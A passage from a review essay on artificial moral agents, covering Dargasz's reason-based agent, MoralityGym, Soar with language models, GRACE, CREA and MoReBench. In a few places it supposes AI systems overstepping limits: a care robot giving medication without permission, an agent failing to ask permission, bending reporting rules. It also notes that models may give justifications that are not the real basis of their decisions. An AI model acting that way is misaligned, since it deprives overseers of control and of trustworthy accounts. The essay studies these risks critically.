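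Dargasz argues that the rival had adapted to peculiarities of one simulation, whereas the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat. The argument is convincing about where the person fell in, since real accidents do not happen at one fixed spot. It is less convincing about waiting for the bridge to clear, because a human rescuer would look at how badly the swimmer was struggling before knocking someone else into the river.

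The reason-based agent cannot take such evidence into account, which Dargasz acknowledges as a serious limitation. In one test, every run began with a conflict between the two obligations. A person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step, and a collision on the bridge had a 50 per cent chance of pushing someone in. Over 1,000 runs, the agent pushed people in 450 times and rescued people only 413 times. It kept the same ranking because its rules do not include probabilities.

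The agent's skills also failed to transfer when its surroundings changed. When Dargasz made people fall into the water from a bridge instead of the shore, the agent kept heading for the shore and made 99 rescues in the 396 runs where someone fell in. Its moral rules were still correct, and training a new rescue network was enough to fix the problem. The rival did even worse, with 61 rescues in 791 such runs, and needed complete retraining. Separating reasons from skills therefore made the agent easier to repair, but it still could not adapt to the change on its own.

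The largest test used a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four moving people. The reason-based agent still delivered every package and made 568 rescues in 577 runs with someone in the water. Dargasz could not train the rival there, because calculating how heavily to reward moral behaviour took longer than a two-hour limit. Agents without a cognitive architecture can evidently have scaling problems too, even in a world this small.

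Dargasz lists several other simplifications. The people follow fixed paths, and the agent cannot treat one differently from another. The judge was a program with hard-coded rules, although people are meant to take that role, which raises the question of whose moral views should count. The agent also puts every moral obligation ahead of its delivery. When a person was stuck in the water but in no danger, it took the shortest path to them instead of a slightly longer one that would have let it deliver the package first.

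### Is MoralityGym the missing benchmark?

Dargasz also complains that researchers have no common set of tests for moral agents. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers one, with 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals or robots. It can move in four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is next to it by pulling a lever or pushing a character.

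The researcher supplies a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of importance. For each norm, the agent gets a mark M between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights are so unequal that a gain of 0.01 on one norm counts for more than perfect scores on all the norms ranked below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

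In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley. The formula gives these scores under two possible rankings:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
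| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores almost as well as one that saves two of them. An agent can therefore get a nearly perfect overall score despite allowing avoidable deaths, so readers also need its score on each norm, which Rosen and colleagues provide.

They tested four trained agents and one that acted at random, using four rankings of the norms. The agent that lost reward whenever it violated a norm came first in all 14 reported combinations of scenario and ranking, scoring from 0.786 to 0.996. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task scored 0.037 in the ordinary switch problem. A third agent was trained with a standard safety method to seek reward while keeping violations below a limit. It usually came second, but in two scenarios involving self-sacrifice it did worse than the random agent, scoring 0.849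 against 0.955 in one and 0.792 against 0.818 in the other. This is probably because the top norm in those scenarios forbids harming people by pushing them, which an agent moving at random seldom does.

Scores also fell as the scenarios became more complicated, even when the ranking stayed the same. The best agent scored 0.935 on the ordinary switch problem and 0.786 on a more complex one called Switch7, while the safety method's score fell from 0.890 to 0.470. The moral rule in both problems was to minimise harm, so these agents had more trouble working out how to follow the rule than knowing what it was.

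Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out emotion and social context. Its strict ranking also cannot represent a dilemma between two equally strong norms.

MoralityGym partly fills the gap. Its code is public, and different agents can face the same scenarios and receive comparable scores. A Soar agent could be one of them, because the environment can provide its facts by name, but all the agents trained so far used reinforcement learning.

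However, the score measures obedience to whatever ranking the researcher chose. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* describes the same practice in research on agents that follow norms, where researchers stipulate which norms are moral and then call compliance moral behaviour. This gives a clear criterion, but an agent could get a perfect score by obeying a terrible ranking. The scenarios are also far from the typical cases, agreed by experts in each field, that Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended in their 2020 survey. A high score would be weak evidence that an agent could look after a patient.

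### Are these agents as narrow?

| System | Options at each moment | Others present | Moral rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues | About 30 destinations | One or two robots | Protect others first, then itself |
| Vanderelst and Winfield | Up to five destinations | One robot | Asimov's three laws |
| Dargasz | Six actions | Up to four moving people | Two ranked obligations |
| Rosen and colleagues | Six actions | People, animals and robots | Up to seven ranked norms |

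Other test worlds for learning agents are similar. Dargasz describes a "public civility game", in which an agent should put rubbish in a bin instead of pushing it at somebody else, and a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat the ghosts.

Most of these choice sets are larger than those in Hajdas's review, where few systems had more than four options. But nearly all the extra options are ways of moving around. Designers also supplied the moral standards, as they did in eight of the nine systems he reviewed. This includes the agent that learned its ranking from a judge, because a programmer had written that ranking into the judge.

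The learning agents are less narrow in one respect, because they can find useful sequences of actions that no designer listed. Six actions over 20 steps give about 3.7 quadrillion possible sequences. The rival agent in the bridge world found a useful one when it went to wait where somebody would fall in. The Soar home robot has only three replies, so it lacks this freedom. But DIARC's planner also combines basic actions into new plans, so an agent with a cognitive architecture can have this freedom too.

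On the whole, the comparison is evidence against the architecture being the main cause of these limits. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison group included more well-funded projects, since one of the four is a student's thesis and two are small robot experiments. MoralityGym had nine authors and access to South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, yet it too uses trolley problems. These were chosen because they isolate particular moral distinctions, so the narrow subject matter was at least partly deliberate.

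Both groups also use methods that have handled much larger tasks outside ethics. Rosen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning now helps train advanced systems for controlling robots and reasoning in language models, and Soar flew simulated military aircraft for days at a time. Yet both methods have produced only small moral agents, which suggests that the limits come from something the moral projects have in common.

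## Does adding a language model remove the limits?

In most of the systems described so far, people had to translate each situation into the program's own symbols and list its basic actions in advance. A language model can take over much of that work. Suppose the clinic's robot gives a language model the bus driver's records and his remark that he has blacked out twice this month. The model could connect the blackouts with his job without a rule about buses, because its training text included a lot about driving and fainting. It could also suggest steps that no designer listed, such as asking whether he is due to drive that afternoon or offering to help him tell his employer.

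This eases several of the earlier difficulties without removing any of them completely:

| Earlier difficulty | What a language model changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People translate each case into symbols | It accepts ordinary language | It may misread the case or overlook a fact |
| Designers list the options | It proposes its own | The robot must be able to carry them out |
| Writing knowledge takes years | It starts with broad general knowledge | It knows little about the particular patient and can state falsehoods |
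| Rules need more and more exceptions | It can apply a vague principle to a new case | Somebody must decide which answers are acceptable |
| Planning many interacting tasks takes too long | It can suggest a reasonable plan quickly | Finding the best plan is as hard as before |

A robot's body can still limit the actions it can choose from. If the care robot loses contact with its supervisor, a language model might suggest borrowing a neighbour's telephone, but a robot that can only carry trays can't do that. Agents that work entirely in software have fewer such restrictions.

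### A language model inside Soar

Some researchers leave the cognitive architecture in control and add a language model that it can use. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar agent of this kind, connected to the AI2-Thor simulator. The language model translates what people say into symbols, supplies common-sense knowledge, and turns Soar's symbols back into sentences. Soar stores the memories, does the planning, and selects the actions.

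In CogRec, which recommends films and local businesses, the language model also helps to write the rules. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CogRec*, give an example in which one rule favours *Dune* because of its genre and another favours *The Godfather* because of its rating. Soar has no basis for choosing, so it reaches an impasse. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It sends the language model the user's history, the two films and the reason for the impasse.
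2. The model replies with a choice and numbered reasons.
3. A converter turns the reasons into conditions and the choice into an action.
4. Soar stores the result as a new production rule, so it need not ask again in similar cases.

Hu and colleagues report significant gains in accuracy from tests of CogRec on three public datasets, two of which cover more than 50,000 items each. That is far more options than any moral system in Hajdas's review had to choose from, although recommending an item is only one kind of action.

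The new rule can be much broader than the advice behind it. In another of their examples, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is a cyberpunk classic. Soar's new rule selects any candidate in any genre the user likes, whether or not it is a classic. That error does little harm with films. But suppose a care robot asks whether it may give medication without permission, and the model's answer is yes because the patient is in severe pain, the supervisor is out of reach and the drug is harmless. If the converter omits the third reason, Soar will store a rule that also allows dangerous drugs. An engineer could read and correct that rule, but would have to do so before the robot used it.

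*NL2CA* (2025) instead uses a language model to turn people's written descriptions of their experience into production rules. In most earlier work, researchers asked the model directly how an agent should act in an unfamiliar situation. In nursing, the NL2CA method could make use of knowledge that nurses have but no manual contains, though a nurse would still need to check that each rule matched the meaning of the account.

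Language models could also make it quicker to learn an architecture. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting program from ACT-R to Soar and back, with six attempts in each direction. They reported syntax error rates of 67 per cent in the first drafts for Soar and 72 per cent in those for ACT-R. Experts corrected the drafts over two to three rounds on average until every version worked. The team used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which are much weaker than current models, so the error rates are out of date. Moral programs will remain harder to test, because a moral rule can run without errors and still be wrong, and that kind of mistake is harder to see than a miscount.

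### An architecture around a language model

The other approach puts the language model at the centre. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University proposed CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), a template for designing such agents. It gives the model a working memory, long-term memories and a decision cycle, all borrowed from older architectures.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents of this type, which keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files written in ordinary language. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent adds its experiences to a "memory stream". The program feeds the important memories from each day to the language model, which writes a plan for the next day. Anyone can read the memories and the plan, but the step between them takes place inside a neural network.

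GRACE is designed to keep the moral part of that step open to inspection. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design that Dargasz used for the package-delivering agent on the bridge. A logic-based moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible. The agent, which may be a language model, chooses how to act within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them. A human overseer or committee can correct the moral module case by case.

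Their main example is an imaginary therapy assistant, though they say they are not endorsing the use of AI for therapy. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect sensitive information and to follow the patient's expressed wishes, and the second has priority.

1. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is sensitive, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing.
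2. The overseer objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds this rule and ranks it above privacy.
3. The patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with following the patient's wishes, and no ranking settles the matter. The module permits both.
4. The language model decides. If it tries to call for help, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

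An investigator can trace everything up to the third step, but the hardest decision then goes to the component that is hardest to inspect. The overseer could prevent this by ranking reports of danger above the patient's wishes, but the assistant might then call an ambulance over a remark the patient did not mean seriously. The module also relies on something else to recognise a foreseeable risk. "I will hurt myself" is easy to recognise, but many people in danger speak much less directly.

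Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept versions, one of which uses a language model, and are still building the full system. They have not yet tested how reliably it follows its moral rules or how well it learns from real overseers.

### An advisor that questions its first answer

In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) built and tested a complete system called CREA. A user types in a moral dilemma and receives advice along with a record of the reasoning. CREA follows their Cognitive–Reflective Equilibration Model, which combines two ideas. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that people revise their ways of thinking when they encounter something that does not fit. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people justify moral views by adjusting their judgments and principles until each supports the other, a state he called reflective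 equilibrium.

The procedure has 20 steps in four stages:

1. **Cognitive processing (steps 1–6).** The system forms an intuitive judgment, finds relevant ethical principles and compares the two. If they agree completely, it writes its decision and skips to step 18.
2. **Reflective processing (steps 7–15).** If they conflict, the system considers whether it can resolve the conflict. If not, it stops and explains why. Otherwise, it explores alternative principles, produces counterarguments and scores the reasons for and against each possible judgment.
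3. **Equilibration (steps 16–17).** If the support for one judgment exceeds the opposition by at least 30 points, the system adopts it. If not, it makes a further round of adjustments.
4. **Evaluation (steps 18–20).** The system checks whether the decision is consistent and justifiable, and predicts its results.

Kim and Ahn count the LIDA model of moral decision-making among CREA's forerunners. CREA's counterarguments serve much the same purpose as LIDA's objectors, but CREA has no timer that lets a strong urge win by default, and its objections do not depend on associations the agent has already formed.

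They compared four versions. In the first, a single agent running on one language model carries out the whole procedure. The second divides the work among specialised agents that all use the same model. The third uses five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, at five of the steps. The fourth adds a library of ethical principles and an archive of the system's earlier deliberations.

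The test used 20 dilemmas, ten from social life and ten involving AI. Each of the five models took a turn as the main model and went through every dilemma five times, which makes 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 runs for each version. The five models then scored the advice from 1 to 5:

| | One agent | Several agents | Five models | Five models with library and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4.68 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.81 |
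| Justifiability | 4.63 | 4.66 | 4.79 | 4.83 |
| Following the procedure | 4.57 | 3.98 | 4.07 | 4.10 |
| Fit with ethical principles | 4.11 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.24 |
| Overall | 4.50 | 4.34 | 4.45 | 4.49 |
| Average time per run (seconds) | 56 | 73 | 119 | 207 |

Dividing the work among agents did not improve the advice. Consulting five models raised every score modestly compared with the second version. The full system justified its advice better than the single agent did, and its advice followed ethical principles more closely, but its overall score was almost the same and it took nearly four times as long.

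The large drop in the third row probably comes mainly from the scoring. The judges saw all of the single agent's steps together, although only the first 400 characters of each, but they saw the other versions' steps one at a time. Without seeing steps 2 and 3, a judge cannot tell whether step 4 compares their results correctly. Kim and Ahn found this problem themselves and do not claim that a single agent follows the procedure better.

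The gain from the archive is also uncertain, because the system met the same dilemma 25 times and could retrieve its earlier answers. It would not have this advantage with a new user.

The most serious weakness is that the five models scored their own work. If they share a blind spot, it will affect both the advice and the scores. In an earlier study of the same 20-step procedure, five human experts assessed 25 runs. They gave the final judgments an average of 3.85 out of 5, and 68 per cent of their ratings were 4 or higher. They were stricter than the models about how well the steps followed the procedure, averaging 3.85 compared with the models' 4.25.

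Neither study included a model that answered the question directly. All four versions of CREA follow the 20 steps, so comparing them cannot show whether the steps help. Runs averaged only 11 to 13 steps, but completing the reflective stage and reaching a decision takes at least 17. In many runs, then, the system must have accepted its first judgment or given up on resolving the conflict.

CREA is still an impressive answer to the old limits. It accepts dilemmas from family life or computing without anyone coding the facts, and it produces its own alternatives. It avoids the problem of carrying them out by leaving all action to the user. Kim and Ahn leave it to future user studies to test whether its advice helps people make better decisions.

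### How good is the moral reasoning?

A system that can discuss any dilemma may still discuss it badly. In a survey presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Snoswell and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers tested whether models reached particular verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning.

Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to how researchers prepare the cases. In nearly all the papers, the scenario already highlighted the morally relevant facts, which they compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. The bus driver's case would be a much better test if the model had to find his job among 5,000 facts and then ask when he next drives.

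They also doubt that most hard cases have a single correct answer. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable.

*MoReBench* (2025) follows part of this advice by scoring the reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a critically harmful feature to +3 for a critically important one.

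The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on 500 of the scenarios. They scored the models' "thinking traces", the text a model writes while working towards its answer. The figures are percentages of criteria satisfied:

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
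| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how competing considerations should be balanced. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that relying on the tutor could weaken students' own thinking and cause them to lose games in the near future. In some traces, Claude recommended a "nuanced compromise" without specifying what it was.

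A language model did the grading here too, but the researchers first checked it against human experts on more than 7,000 judgments. They also had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments received similar scores, so the criteria do not seem to favour either conclusion.

All 14 models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better. Their progress in mathematics or programming is little evidence of this, because scores on MoReBench had almost no correlation with scores in those subjects. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same company, possibly because they wrote down less of their reasoning. A low score can therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or that it left good reasoning out of the trace. For several of the commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the trace.

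Other work tries to improve the reasoning. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open models and found that prompts based on values and ethical theories made their judgments more consistent, and that prompt quality mattered more than model size. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models to apply a chosen theory to unfamiliar cases, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning. Both methods make a model easier to steer, but like MoralityGym's rankings, they do not show whether the chosen theory is a good one.

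Nearly all this evidence comes from written answers. *TPvG* (2026), which studies how models' moral decisions change when they receive feedback over several rounds, notes that nobody in its experiments faced real shocks or lost real money. It also states that it does not aim to certify models as morally competent. A model can write that an agent should stop and ask for permission, then fail to do so while running a clinic's computer system.

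### A different answer the second time

Given the same facts and rules, a Soar agent will normally make the same choice, but a language model may not. Kim and Ahn warn that the same dilemma, posed twice, can produce different judgments with different reasons. They set their models to vary as little as possible, but some variation remained, so they ran each dilemma five times with each main model. They do not report how often the advice changed, and their consistency score does not measure this because the judges rated each run separately.

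Snoswell and colleagues report that 28 of the papers they surveyed measured consistency, either between similar cases or when researchers repeated a question, and they call the results so far discouraging.

Inconsistent answers are a moral problem as well as a technical one, because two patients who ask the clinic's robot to keep the same secret ought to get the same treatment. A designer could have the model answer each question five times and send the case to a nurse if the answers differ. This would catch inconsistent answers but not a mistake the model makes every time.

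### Can anyone inspect the reasoning?

Bickley and Torgler argued that an architecture lets investigators find out how a machine reached a bad decision. A language model can explain its decision in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a list of production rules but may not describe what produced the decision. None of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. CREA's 20-step record may not describe how it reached a decision either, since a language model writes every step.

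*Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes judging such systems by their behaviour, using ten criteria that include sensitivity to context, willingness to accept correction and partial transparency. In the paper's illustration of these criteria, ChatGPT-4o plays the ethical control system of a driverless bus and briefly justifies its decisions. This shows that a model can give sensible answers when somebody asks it a moral question. It is weaker evidence about a bus in traffic, where the system would have to recognise a moral question without being asked.

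In *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024) treat transparency as a matter of degree. The least transparent systems are black boxes, followed by black boxes with explanations added afterwards, systems whose learning process people understand, and systems in which people can follow every major decision step by step. They think the transparency an agent needs depends on its design and purpose, and they value transparency mainly as a way to find and correct errors.

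But a traceable system is little help if it cannot interpret the situation. Suppose the clinic's robot has a rule about blackouts and pilots but none about bus drivers. After a crash, an engineer could establish that the robot stayed silent because no rule matched. The passengers would have been better off with a less transparent system that recognised the danger. Jahn and colleagues similarly argue that purely rule-based designs need rules that already capture the full moral complexity of the setting, which they think is hardly ever possible for general-purpose systems.

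How much transparency is worth giving up depends on the task. Hand-coded rules are better for a robot managing a locked medicine cabinet, because it can check the label, the dose and the doctor's permission, and a wrong exception could kill someone. They work poorly for listening to a frightened patient, who may reveal important facts through a hint or a change of subject.

Many tasks need both a language model and explicit rules. A language model could listen to the patient and record "agreed to tell her son", and a Soar rule could then permit the robot to tell him. But if she had only said "I suppose so" while her son stood next to her, the record would be false and the rule would still fire. If the robot had kept the conversation, an engineer could at least compare the record with her words and find the mistake.
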